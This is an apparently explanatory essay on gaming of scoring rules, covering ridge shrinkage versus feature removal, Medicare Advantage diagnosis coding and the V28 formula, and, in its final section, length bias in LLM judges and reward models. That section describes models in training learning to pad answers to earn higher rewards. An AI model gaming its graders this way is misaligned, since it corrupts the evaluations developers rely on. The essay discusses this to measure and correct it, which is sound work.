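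A designer who can commit would choose weights of exactly 1 and 0 in this example, giving an error of 4. The best second weight is zero only because of the particular numbers used, and a small change to them would make it slightly positive or negative. The two features are equally easy to game, so the second feature's own manipulability is not the reason for dropping it.

### One penalty for all the weights

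Institutions often cannot set each weight freely. A government agency, for example, may have an established procedure for fitting its formula and find it hard to defend adjusting individual weights by hand. Kaur and colleagues therefore study a designer who can only remove features and apply ridge regression, which uses a single penalty to shrink the weights of all the remaining features.

In their main model, all agents have the same manipulation costs, so there is no manipulation noise. The harm comes from the intercept, which the designer fits to data from before anyone gamed the rule and then leaves alone. Scores are therefore too high on average. For a single feature with a best-fitting weight of 1 and a manipulation cost of *c*, the excess error is

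(*w* − 1)² + (*w*² / *c*)²

This has the same form as the worked example, except that the second term measures the average inflation instead of its spread. A designer who knew the cost and could adjust the intercept would eliminate that term without changing any weights.

Suppose two uncorrelated features, A and B, each have a variance of 1 and a best-fitting weight of 1. Agents shift A by 4 times its weight but cannot change B. The designer cannot adjust the intercept.

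| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to past data | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| One penalty for both | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose each weight freely | 0.28 | 1 | 0.62 |

A single penalty strong enough to control the gaming of A also throws away most of the information in B. Removing A is slightly better, because B can then keep its full weight. Choosing the weights separately would be better still, but this designer cannot do that.

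Kaur and colleagues prove a general bound on how much worse the two tools are than freely chosen weights, with the intercept fixed in both cases. For any set of features the designer keeps, and with the best penalty for that set,

excess error ≤ predictive information lost − strategic burden relieved + gap from unequal costs

The *predictive information lost* is what the removed features contributed to prediction that the remaining features cannot reproduce. The loss is small when the removed features were weak predictors or when the remaining features contain the same information, and a small loss favours removal.

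The *strategic burden* of a set of features is the smallest possible sum of two losses, one from moving the weights away from their best fit and one from the inflation that remains. Removing a feature reduces this burden more when the feature has a large weight and is easy to manipulate.

The *gap from unequal costs* arises because a single penalty cannot shrink the weights of some features more than others. The gap disappears if the remaining features are all equally easy to manipulate, and grows as they differ more. Removing a feature therefore helps if it is much easier to manipulate than the rest.

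The table below lists the terms for features A and B. The third row is the actual gap, which the theorem bounds from above.

| | Keep both | Remove A |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information lost | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic burden relieved | 0 | 0.62 |
| Gap from unequal costs | 0.47 | 0 |
| Excess over freely chosen weights | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Removing A always loses more in information than it saves in burden, because a designer who can choose the weights freely would already have set A's weight to zero if that were better. In this model, removal is therefore worthwhile only if it also narrows the gap from unequal costs, so a feature's manipulability matters mainly in comparison with that of the other features.

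Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with four uncorrelated features, two of which are easier to manipulate. When those two are equally easy to manipulate, the best design often keeps both and increases the penalty. Their formula implies that the best design drops both at once when they become about seven and a half times as easy to manipulate as the other two. If one is much easier to manipulate than the other, the best design may drop only that one.

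They conclude that when a designer has to keep the most easily manipulated features, for instance because the law requires it, audits or stricter reporting rules can make those features harder to manipulate. A single penalty will then work better, because the features differ less in how hard they are to manipulate. In a simulation of Medicare payments, the best design they found kept some of the diagnoses that insurers inflate most.

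### Substitute features

Removing a feature loses the least information when there is a *substitute feature* that is harder to manipulate and carries much of the same information. The size of the loss depends on the correlation between the two features. If the removed feature has a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and the substitute adds nothing while both are in the rule, the loss is 1 minus the square of their correlation. The loss is only 0.04 at a correlation of 0.98, but it rises to 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5, so a weakly correlated substitute doesn't help much.

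Kaur and colleagues tested this with four features. The first was a strong predictor that agents could manipulate, and the second was a substitute that was harder to manipulate and had no weight in the best-fitting rule. They varied the correlation between the two and how easily agents could manipulate the first, then searched every combination of features for the one with the lowest error. The lowest error always came from either keeping all four features or dropping only the first. Dropping the first gave the lower error when it was easy enough to manipulate and closely enough correlated with the substitute.

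A search that ranked features by their weight in the original rule would discard this substitute, because its weight there is zero. The substitute becomes useful only after the designer removes the first feature and refits the rule. With a correlation of 0.98, refitting raises the substitute's weight from 0 to 0.98.

That new weight also gives agents a reason to manipulate the substitute. If they shift it by half its weight, their scores rise by 0.5 × 0.98², or 0.48. If the intercept isn't corrected, this adds 0.23 to the average squared error, almost six times the 0.04 added by removing the original feature. So a designer needs to know how manipulable the substitute will be at its new weight, which is hard to estimate from records made when it had no weight.

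### Unknown manipulation costs

The designer in these examples knows how agents will respond. Kaur and colleagues also consider a designer who knows only a range of possible responses. In their first example, a single feature has a variance of 1 and a best-fitting weight of 1. Agents shift the feature by *k* times its weight, and the designer knows only that *k* is between 0.5 and 2.5. Kaur and colleagues compare rules by their largest excess error over this range.

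One option is to keep the full weight and set the intercept for the middle of the range by subtracting 1.5 from every score. If *k* is 0.5 or 2.5, every score is off by 1, so the worst-case excess error is 1. The other option is to halve the weight with ridge regression and leave the intercept alone. The lost information adds 0.25 to the error. Scores are inflated by at most 2.5 × 0.5² = 0.625, which adds up to 0.625² ≈ 0.39, so the worst-case excess error is 0.64.

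Shrinkage can therefore be safer than correcting the intercept, but the designer can do both. With a weight of 0.5 and an intercept set for the middle of the range, the worst-case excess error falls to 0.31. A weight of 0.59 lowers it to 0.29. Removal gives an excess error of 1 for every *k*, so it is no better than keeping the full weight and correcting the intercept.

Uncertainty about *k* has the same effect in this calculation as differences in gaming ability. The intercept can offset average inflation but not the spread around it. Similarly, it can offset the midpoint of the range of possible *k* values but not the distance from there to either end.

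Kaur and colleagues' second example adds a substitute feature with a correlation of 0.98. The designer knows that agents shift the substitute by half its weight, but is as uncertain about the original feature as before. The last two rows below apply the same formula to rules they did not compare.

| Rule | Worst-case excess error |
|---|---|
| Original feature at full weight, intercept corrected | 1 |
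| Substitute only, no penalty | 0.270 |
| Both features, one penalty | 0.240 |
| Substitute only, with a penalty | 0.172 |
| Substitute only, no penalty, intercept corrected | 0.040 |
| Both features, weights chosen freely, intercept corrected | 0.026 |

The best of the first four rules removes the uncertain feature and shrinks the substitute's weight. Removing the feature without shrinking that weight is worse than keeping both features with a penalty. If the designer can correct the intercept, removal does far better, because the designer knows exactly how much agents will inflate the substitute. The best rule overall still gives the uncertain feature a weight of about 0.25, but this reduces the worst case by only 0.014. With such a good substitute, a designer might reasonably accept that small loss to get a simpler rule.

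Kaur and colleagues also prove that misjudging the cost of manipulating a feature can affect a rule's error only if the rule keeps that feature.

Removal is clearly better if the designer cannot put an upper limit on *k*, for example because agents might automate their gaming. Any weight other than zero then has an unlimited worst-case error, while removal loses at most the information in the feature. If *k* has a known limit, even a very high one, a small enough weight is better than removal. For example, if *k* could be anything from 0 to 200, the best weight would be 0.04 and the worst-case excess error 0.95, as in the last row of the earlier table.

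### What the results depend on

These results assume linear rules, quadratic manipulation costs, clean training data and outcomes that gaming does not affect.

With quadratic costs, agents game a feature in proportion to its weight, but some gaming is all or nothing, such as ticking a box on a form. Suppose that half the agents in the worked example shift the feature by 4 whenever its weight is above zero. The excess error becomes (*w* − 1)² + 4*w*², and the best weight is 0.2, with an excess error of 0.80, compared with 1 for removal. Shrinkage still beats removal because a smaller weight reduces the effect of the same shift, but the advantage is much smaller than with quadratic costs.

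Ball constructs a nonlinear rule that predicts better than any linear one when gaming ability varies enough, though it relies on agents hitting one of two exact feature values, which Ball considers unrealistic. The results also concern rules that output a score. If a rule accepts everyone above a threshold, halving all the weights and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged, so shrinking all the weights together does not discourage gaming. The designer has to change the weights relative to each other, as in the credit-scoring company's case.

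The training data should be free of gaming, because gaming lowers the weights estimated from them. In the worked example, data collected while the weight was 1 give an estimate of 0.2, which is below the best weight of 0.42. A designer who mistook this for an estimate from ungamed data and added a penalty would push the weight even further below the best value. Kaur and colleagues suggest using records from before the rule existed, or from a similar programme in which nobody gains by gaming.

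If changing a feature also improves the outcome, giving it less weight discourages improvement as well as gaming. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who wants to encourage agents' effort will choose a higher weight than one who cares only about accuracy, and that this can reverse their advice to set the weight below the fixed point.

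## Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage payments

More than half of the people in Medicare now get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The rest have traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The government pays the private insurers according to their patients' recorded diagnoses. In 2024 it began to phase in a formula that leaves out some of the diagnoses that these insurers had been recording unusually often. This change removes features from a payment rule on a larger scale than any experiment could, but without an experiment's controls.

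### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

An insurer receives a fixed annual payment for each patient, regardless of how much care the patient needs. If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers could profit by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore gives each patient a *risk score*, the sum of weights for age, sex, a few other personal details and the diagnoses recorded the year before. A score of 1 represents average spending in traditional Medicare.

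*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average patient.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Having both diabetes and heart failure | 0.112 |
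| Total | 1.034 |

(KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total is right only with 0.360.)

CMS divides the total by 1.067 to keep the average score at 1, because scores drift upwards over time. It then cuts the result by 5.9% to offset the extra diagnoses that private insurers record. The final score is 0.912, for which CMS pays the insurer about $10,900. If the insurer then searches the man's medical file and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the total rises by 0.186 and the payment by almost $2,000, or 18%, though he is no sicker than before.

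The 5.9% cut hardly weakens this incentive. Without it, the extra diagnosis would be worth $2,092 to the insurer, and with it, $1,968.

### Why private insurers record more

CMS estimates the weights from traditional Medicare records. The core assumption, according to *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, is that two people with the same recorded diagnoses are equally ill, whichever kind of Medicare they have.

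But the people who record the diagnoses have different incentives. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors and outpatient clinics by procedure, so they gain little by recording conditions that were not the main reason for a visit. When they leave out a condition, the formula attributes the cost of treating it to the patient's age, sex and other diagnoses.

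The government can therefore overpay an insurer that reports only accurate diagnoses. Suppose that 100 people of the same age and sex cost $10,000 each a year, except for 20 with a condition that adds $5,000 (the numbers are invented). Doctors in traditional Medicare record the condition for only 10 of the 20. Least squares fitted to these records gives a base payment of $10,556, which includes some of the cost of the unrecorded cases, and a weight of $4,444 for the diagnosis. A private insurer with identical patients records all 20 cases and receives $1,144,444. Its patients cost $1,100,000, so the government overpays by 4%. The school in the earlier example had the same problem when parents began to count their books more carefully.

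Insurers have two main ways of finding more diagnoses. In a *chart review*, the insurer or a contractor searches a patient's medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for conditions that the doctor did not report. In a *health risk assessment*, the insurer questions the patient, who often gets a reward for taking part. KFF notes that a condition identified this way can count towards payment even if nobody treats it during the year.

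Researchers and officials use the term *coding intensity* for the tendency to record more diagnoses. *Upcoding* often means the same thing, though some writers reserve it for exaggeration. Exaggeration is hard to distinguish from more thorough diagnosis in the data. For example, CMS began to count dementia diagnoses towards payment in 2019. *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment* reports that new diagnoses then rose among private insurers' patients while continuing to fall in traditional Medicare. Insurers may have been exaggerating, or doctors may have been catching cases they used to miss, since these patients had previously received fewer dementia diagnoses than people in traditional Medicare. The study leaves the question open, and its data end in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people away from doctors.

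### Estimates of the overpayment

MedPAC compares private insurers' patients with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference in average risk score to coding. The last column below shows what is left of that difference after CMS's cut.

| Year | Risk scores above traditional Medicare | Overpayment after the cut |
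|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8% | 2% |
| 2020 | 12% | 5% |
| 2023 | 17% | 10% |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% |

MedPAC puts the 2026 overpayment from coding at about $22 billion. KFF attributes a figure of $28 billion to MedPAC for the same year, but $22 billion fits the other numbers better. Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026) relays MedPAC's estimate that Medicare Advantage costs at least 14%, or $76 billion, more than traditional Medicare would for the same people. At that rate, 4% is worth just under $22 billion. (Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy that campaigns for lower payments, and it helps to fund KFF's work on the subject.)

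The projection for 2026 could turn out wrong. In early 2025, the USC Schaeffer Center's *Improving Medicare Advantage by Accounting for Large Differences in Upcoding Across Plans* cited a MedPAC estimate of 13%, or $50 billion, for 2024. MedPAC has since lowered that estimate to 8%, using actual risk scores for that year.

Favourable selection is a larger source of overpayment than coding. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) attributes about $57 billion to favourable selection, which means that the people who choose private insurers would cost less than their risk scores predict even if everyone coded in the same way. Removing a diagnosis because insurers over-report it does not address this overpayment.

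Coding also varies greatly between insurers. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), by the health economist Richard Kronick and colleagues, covers 193 insurers. According to Fortune's *Medicare Advantage's diagnosing tactics made insurers like UnitedHealthGroup $33 billion richer* (2025), Kronick considers the most important finding to be that some insurers code much more aggressively than others and gain billions of dollars by it. Like a correction to the intercept, a uniform cut of 5.9% offsets only the average coding inflation, so it takes too little from these insurers and too much from those that code like traditional Medicare.

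### Objections to the estimates

MedPAC's method counts all extra illness among private insurers' patients as extra coding. Its analyst Andy Johnson acknowledges this limitation in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation* (2026). If private insurers attract people who are sicker than others of the same age and sex, the method overestimates extra coding.

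Two studies that try to adjust for differences in health still find large differences in coding. One of them, *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025), uses death rates to estimate how ill each insurer's patients are. In 2014 data, it found that coding inflated risk scores by 8.4% on average, and by 3.4% to 12.7% for the eight largest insurers. About 68% of patients were in contracts whose inflation exceeded CMS's cut to risk scores, which was then about 4.9%.

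*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* compares the rates at which private insurers in the same area diagnosed people who had switched from traditional Medicare. Patients in the contracts with the highest adjusted rates received relevant procedures and prescriptions less often than patients in lower-ranked contracts. If they had been sicker, one would expect them to have received more treatment.

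Critics have also challenged the larger estimate, of $57 billion for favourable selection. *Digging into MedPACs Medicare Advantage Estimates* (2024), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues that low spending is an unreliable sign of good health. Members of ethnic minorities are more likely to choose private insurers, and may have spent less in traditional Medicare because they received less care. If so, part of the $57 billion reflects unmet need. This argument is weaker against the coding estimates, which do not compare spending.

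KFF reports a lower estimate from CMS staff, who calculated that if the new payment formula had applied in 2022, the overpayment from coding after the cut would have been between 1.5% and 2.0%, compared with 10% under the old formula. KFF considers this compatible with MedPAC's estimate of 4% for 2026, because coding intensity has grown every year and the CMS calculation leaves out the growth since 2022.

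### What the V28 model removed

The new formula, Version 28 (V28), replaced V24 in three yearly steps and has determined the whole risk score since 2026. One of CMS's principles for designing the formula is to guard against discretionary coding, and CMS applied this principle to V28 in three ways.

First, V28 drops some conditions entirely. Kaur and colleagues cite protein-calorie malnutrition and angina pectoris (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) as examples. Zapzalka and colleagues found signs of false reporting for several diagnoses, including malnutrition.

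Second, it keeps some conditions but no longer accepts some of the codes that used to count as evidence for them. Johnson found that these exclusions mainly affect vascular disease, mental health, blood disorders and immune disorders.

Third, it gives the same weight to milder and more serious forms of some conditions. Diabetes now has the same weight with or without complications, and three levels of heart failure also share a weight. MedPAC (2024) took this to mean that insurers were recording the more serious forms too often, rather than the condition as a whole. With equal weights, an insurer still gains by recording diabetes, but gains nothing by moving a patient from "diabetes" to "diabetes with complications".

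Johnson measured the effect by calculating 2024 risk scores under both formulas. Private insurers' enrollees scored 18% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9% higher under V28, a difference of 8.8 percentage points before rounding. V28 determined only a third of each score in 2024, but Johnson estimates that payments would have been $10 billion higher under V24 alone.

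The coding gap narrowed most for the insurers that had coded most intensively:

| Insurer's coding gap under V24 | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Below −10% | +0.3 |
| −10% to 0% | −1.6 |
| 0% to 5% | −7.9 |
| 5% to 10% | −5.0 |
| 10% to 15% | −5.5 |
| 15% to 20% | −8.5 |
| 20% to 25% | −11.5 |
| Above 25% | −23.3 |

At each level between 10% and 25%, where most patients are, V28 removed roughly half of the gap. The differences between these insurers also shrank by about half as a result, which the uniform cut cannot do.

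Part of the coding gap remains because V28 still counts many of the diagnoses behind it. Johnson examined the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap under V24. The codes that V28 excludes accounted for 30% of the difference in how often insurers and traditional Medicare recorded these conditions, and 14 codes made up most of that 30%. The other 70% came from codes that V28 retains, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity, and 29 of these codes accounted for 52% of the whole difference. V28 now gives equal weights to the different forms of two of these four conditions.

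These results show the effect of V28 before insurers had much time to respond. The 2024 scores use diagnoses from 2023, and V24 still determined two-thirds of the score for 2024. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage and opportunities for further research*, say that insurers' responses to V28 still need study. MedPAC's projections assume that, apart from the effect of V28, the gap will grow by 0.7 percentage points a year, as it did under V24 from 2023 to 2024. At that pace, insurers would need more than 12 years to regain the 8.8 points. At the average pace from 2017 to 2022, when the gap grew from 8% to 17%, they would need about five.

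CMS had already left out some conditions because of differences in coding in an earlier version of the formula, introduced in 2014. MedPAC estimates that that version narrowed the gap by 2 to 2.5 percentage points, but by 2022 the gap was wider than in 2015.

### Accuracy and benefits under V28

MedPAC and Johnson judge V28 by how much it narrows the coding gap, which is different from how well it predicts spending. A formula that ignored diagnoses would have no coding gap, but it would overpay for healthy patients and underpay for sick ones.

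Comparing the predictive accuracy of V24 and V28 would not show how much accuracy is lost by removing conditions either, because CMS made other changes at the same time. It estimated V28's weights from more recent records (diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019) and regrouped the diagnosis codes. Newer data generally improve accuracy, which could hide a loss from removal. Fitting two formulas to the same recent data, one with the removed conditions and one without, would isolate the effect of removal.

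According to KFF, the insurance industry mainly objects that lower payments will force insurers to cut benefits or charge patients more. Insurers use part of their payments for extras such as dental care. An analysis of V28's first two years, cited by KFF, found that insurers passed on 17% to 24% of the expected reduction to patients and absorbed the rest. Earlier research on payment changes found that they passed on about half. Patients have therefore lost less under V28 than the earlier research would suggest, though some did lose benefits such as allowances for over-the-counter medicines.

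### Diagnoses found only by chart review

Chart reviews nearly always add diagnoses, though they could also make records more accurate by removing mistaken ones. In the 2022 data analyzed in KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers for 1 in 6 Enrollees* (2025), 17% of patients had a payment-raising condition that appeared on a chart review but not on any record of a visit, while only about 1% had a condition deleted.

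| Insurer | Patients with a condition added by chart review |
|---|---|
| Centene | 26% |
| UnitedHealth Group | 23% |
| CVS Health | 19% |
| Elevance Health | 19% |
| Humana | 9% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 4% |

Kaiser Permanente was also the only one of these insurers to delete conditions for more than 1% of its patients. KFF cites an estimate that chart reviews added $24 billion to payments in 2023.

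Under a rule adopted for 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from *unlinked* chart reviews, meaning reviews that the insurer has not tied to a particular visit or hospital stay. CMS has had no way to check whether these diagnoses meet its requirements, including a face-to-face visit, so it has relied on insurers to submit only those that do. MedPAC supported the rule. CMS also proposed re-estimating V28's weights from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending but did not adopt that change.

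The rule keeps every condition in the formula but restricts what counts as evidence of each one, which makes it closer to verification than to removal. A patient's heart failure still raises the payment if a doctor records it at a visit, so the formula loses little information about patients who receive care.

CMS expects the rule to lower payments by 1.5%, which Arnold Ventures estimates at more than $7 billion. MedPAC expects a much smaller effect, because insurers can link the reviews they used to leave unlinked. It found a visit by the same patient on the same dates for 80% of the unlinked reviews from 2023. If insurers link all of those reviews, and they are worth as much as the average review, the saving falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. When CMS proposed the rule, Kronick told HealthLeaders that it was at least a mildly encouraging sign.

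Another reason to expect a modest effect is that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses added by chart review in 2022, according to KFF. Many of those diagnoses were also for vascular disease and would no longer raise payments, because V28 has since narrowed that category.

MedPAC wants CMS to consider ignoring diagnoses from linked chart reviews as well, because traditional Medicare has no equivalent. It has recommended since 2016 excluding diagnoses from health risk assessments.

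### A proposal to remove ten more groups

In *Are Fewer Diagnoses Better?* (2025), Kronick and colleagues propose a larger removal, in which the formula would omit the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the coding gap. They estimate that this would save billions of dollars and bring payments to private insurers closer to the cost of traditional Medicare, according to AIS Health's *New Studies on Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity Seek to Level the Playing Field* (2025).

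Johnson's results make the savings plausible, since a small number of codes accounts for most of the difference in recording. How much accuracy the formula would lose depends on what the ten groups predict. Conditions that insurers record intensively can also be common and expensive. In KFF's example, the insurer receives about $3,800 a year for a patient's heart failure, not counting the extra payment for also having diabetes. If CMS dropped heart failure and refitted the formula, some of that money would still go to patients with heart failure, because they tend to be older and to have other illnesses that the formula counts. The rest would go to patients without the condition. Insurers would then lose money on patients with heart failure and have a reason to avoid them, which risk scores are meant to prevent.

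Other research suggests that the loss of accuracy need not be large. Rose (2016), cited by Kaur and colleagues, found that a payment formula with fewer variables can keep much of a fuller formula's predictive performance. This is possible when the remaining diagnoses act as substitute features for those removed.

AIS Health also describes a rival proposal, which keeps all the diagnoses but replaces the uniform 5.9% cut with a larger cut for insurers that code more intensively. This amounts to giving each insurer its own intercept. The proposal relies heavily on the estimates of each insurer's coding intensity, and an insurer whose patients really are sicker than their age and sex suggest would face an undeserved cut.

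### Testing the proposal on simulated patients

Kaur and colleagues compared removing the ten groups with their own method, which chooses a set of features and a single ridge penalty together. They simulated how insurers would respond because they could not observe responses to a formula that CMS has never used.

1. They generated 5,000 patients with realistic combinations of conditions, based on a national survey whose respondents had no reason to exaggerate.
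2. They gave each patient a cost, using the weights that CMS has published for V28.
3. They set how easily insurers can inflate each diagnosis, using the differences in recording that Kronick and colleagues had reported.
4. They fitted each rule to the uninflated records, let the simulated insurers respond to it, and measured the error that resulted.

The simulated patients had only 30 of V28's 115 condition categories, including six of the ten groups that Kronick and colleagues want to remove.

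The baseline rule kept all 30 categories and shrank their weights with a single penalty. Another rule, also with a penalty, dropped five categories, none of them from the six targeted groups. Its error after manipulation was about 40% lower than the baseline's. It also had a lower error than a rule that dropped all six groups and rules that chose features only by how well they predict or only by how easy they are to inflate.

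The result is weaker support for keeping the targeted groups than it seems. The design with the lowest error kept only 20 categories and left out some of the targeted groups, and its error was only slightly lower than that of the design with 25. In the simulation, dropping a few of these groups hardly changed the error, but dropping all six increased it.

A simulation like this can disprove the rule that the most heavily inflated diagnoses are always the right ones to remove, because removing them did not work best here, even with realistic combinations of illnesses and the weights CMS uses. It cannot show which diagnoses CMS should keep, because that depends on how hard each one is to manipulate, which nobody has measured. The researchers inferred this from how much more often private insurers record each diagnosis than traditional Medicare does. But insurers may record a diagnosis more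 often because it has a high weight, because it is easy to exaggerate, or because traditional Medicare misses real cases. Only the second explanation is a reason to treat the diagnosis as easy to manipulate. The researchers also used the same assumptions about difficulty to choose their design and to test it, which favours their method over rules that ignore difficulty.

Unlike CMS, the simulated government cannot correct the average inflation of scores, so rules that let scores rise have large errors. CMS already cuts scores by 5.9% and has the power to cut them by more. Because all the simulated insurers face the same costs, a government that knew those costs could correct the average exactly, and feature selection would then improve nothing.

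Real insurers differ widely, as the chart-review figures show. The simulation includes a problem that CMS can partly correct, but it leaves out the manipulation noise that these differences create, which is a better reason for removing a diagnosis. Adding insurers with different costs might favour dropping more of the targeted groups, especially those where insurers differ most.

The simulated population also probably has too few people with rare and serious illnesses, because the survey's privacy rules excluded combinations of conditions that few respondents reported. The simulation cannot test whether CMS was right to remove conditions such as malnutrition from V28, because the simulated costs come from V28's own weights, which give the removed conditions no effect on cost.

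### Patient surveys and other substitutes

Another approach is to replace some diagnoses with information that insurers do not supply. Arnold Ventures proposes combining a shorter list of diagnoses with patients' own reports of their health. Medicare could get these reports from surveys it already runs, such as the Health Outcomes Survey. Patients gain nothing by exaggerating their answers.

Researchers at Brown University have tested whether survey answers improve predictions of how much care private insurers' patients use. CAHPR's *Medicare Advantage Research Summary* (2025) reports that a traditional model explained 5.1% of the variation, while models that combined diagnoses with survey answers explained up to 6.0%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is almost a fifth of what the traditional model explained. However, it comes from adding survey answers to the diagnoses, and removing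 some diagnoses at the same time could reduce accuracy by more or less than this gain.

Survey answers have not affected payments so far, so their reliability in past data is weak evidence of how reliable they would be if they did. Insurers already reward patients for completing health risk assessments. If survey answers affected payments, insurers might encourage their sickest patients to respond, or remind patients of their ailments shortly before the survey arrived. Influencing thousands of patients would probably still be harder than searching their files for diagnoses. To adjust each patient's payment, CMS would also need answers from many more people than a sample survey reaches.

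Prescription records are another candidate. Arnold Ventures warns that they could give insurers a reason to encourage overprescribing, and that they miss conditions that have no drug treatment. Gaming a prescription record costs more than adding a code because somebody has to pay for the drug, but it could also harm the patient.

CMS could also make the records from traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage more alike, instead of removing diagnoses or deliberately lowering their weights. Arnold Ventures suggests using two years of diagnoses instead of one for both programs, because doctors in traditional Medicare often record a chronic condition one year and not the next. In the invented example above, they recorded 10 of 20 cases in a year. If each case has a 50% chance of being recorded each year, regardless of whether it was recorded the year before, two years of records would contain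 15 of the 20. The overpayment to an insurer that records every case would fall from 4% to about 2%.

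## Answer length and formatting in automatic judges of AI output

AI developers use automatic judges to grade far more answers than people could read. Here the judge is the decision rule, and the agent is the AI model being graded. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

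### How judges learn to favour long answers

There are two main kinds of judge. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives a question and two answers, with instructions to choose the better one. A *reward model* is a language model with an added final layer that turns an answer into a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, after a person has marked the better answer in each pair. *ODIN* (2024) describes the standard method, which uses the difference in reward to predict the person's choice:

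probability that the person prefers A = logistic(reward of A − reward of B)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a person chooses answer A is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Developers then train a second model to write answers that earn high rewards.

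Like least squares, this method uses only correlations. In *ODIN*'s test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than chance.

People may choose long answers because they contain more information or just because they look thorough. Either way, a model in training can easily add a paragraph or a list, whereas it may be unable to solve a hard problem correctly. Training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely to happen again, so the model needs no information about the judge. An answer can get longer through padding, which is gaming, or through an explanation that the reader needs, which is improvement.

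### Length bias in 2026 judges

Recent results conflict on how much length still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it covers, an order of magnitude smaller than the effects in studies from 2023. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a verbosity bias in all five 2026 LLM judges it covers, although the once-common bias towards answers in a particular position has almost disappeared in them.

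The design of the test explains some of the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was the most biased of the 21 judges, at 0.010. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the same model pairs of answers with equal content, one with extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. It chose the longer answer every time. When two answers are equally good, even a slight preference can decide every comparison. The model penalised obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent detail more than to length.

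Bias also varies between judges. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen and found a strong preference for elaboration in several cheap models and little or none in the most capable models, though they tested some of the most capable on only one or two sets of answers. The judges in the Guardian experiment were models from 2024 and 2025, so the 74% figure may not apply to the strongest judges now in use.

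Zarei and colleagues removed most of the effect of length by changing the summaries instead of the judge. They set a target of 10% of the article's length, counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was close to the target. The longer summary then won only 57% of decided comparisons, and the average difference in length between winners and losers shrank to about one word.

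With length nearly equal, the order of the summaries became more important. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them declare a tie and having them assess each criterion separately reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. The experiment measured the judges' consistency, not their agreement with people. Equalising length also suits summaries better than answers to general questions, because some questions need longer answers than others.

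### Predicting the verdict at equal length

An LLM judge reads the whole answer, so a designer cannot easily exclude length the way they can exclude the number of books from a school's formula. The main solution from 2024 lets the judge decide as usual, then estimates how much length affected its verdicts and subtracts that effect.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Their regression predicts each verdict from three terms:

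probability of winning = logistic(model + *w* × length difference + instruction)

The first term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the third allows for some instructions being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues measure the length difference in standard deviations and pass it through tanh, a function that levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. After fitting the regression, they set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

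In an invented example, the model term is −0.4, the length weight *w* is 1, and the instruction term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of tanh(1), or about 0.76.

| Model's answers | Sum of terms | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.36 | 59% | 40% |
| Same length | −0.4 | 40% | 40% |
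| One standard deviation shorter | −1.16 | 24% | 40% |

The model beats the baseline on the ordinary win rate when it writes long answers and loses badly when it writes short ones. The length-controlled rate is the same in all three cases.

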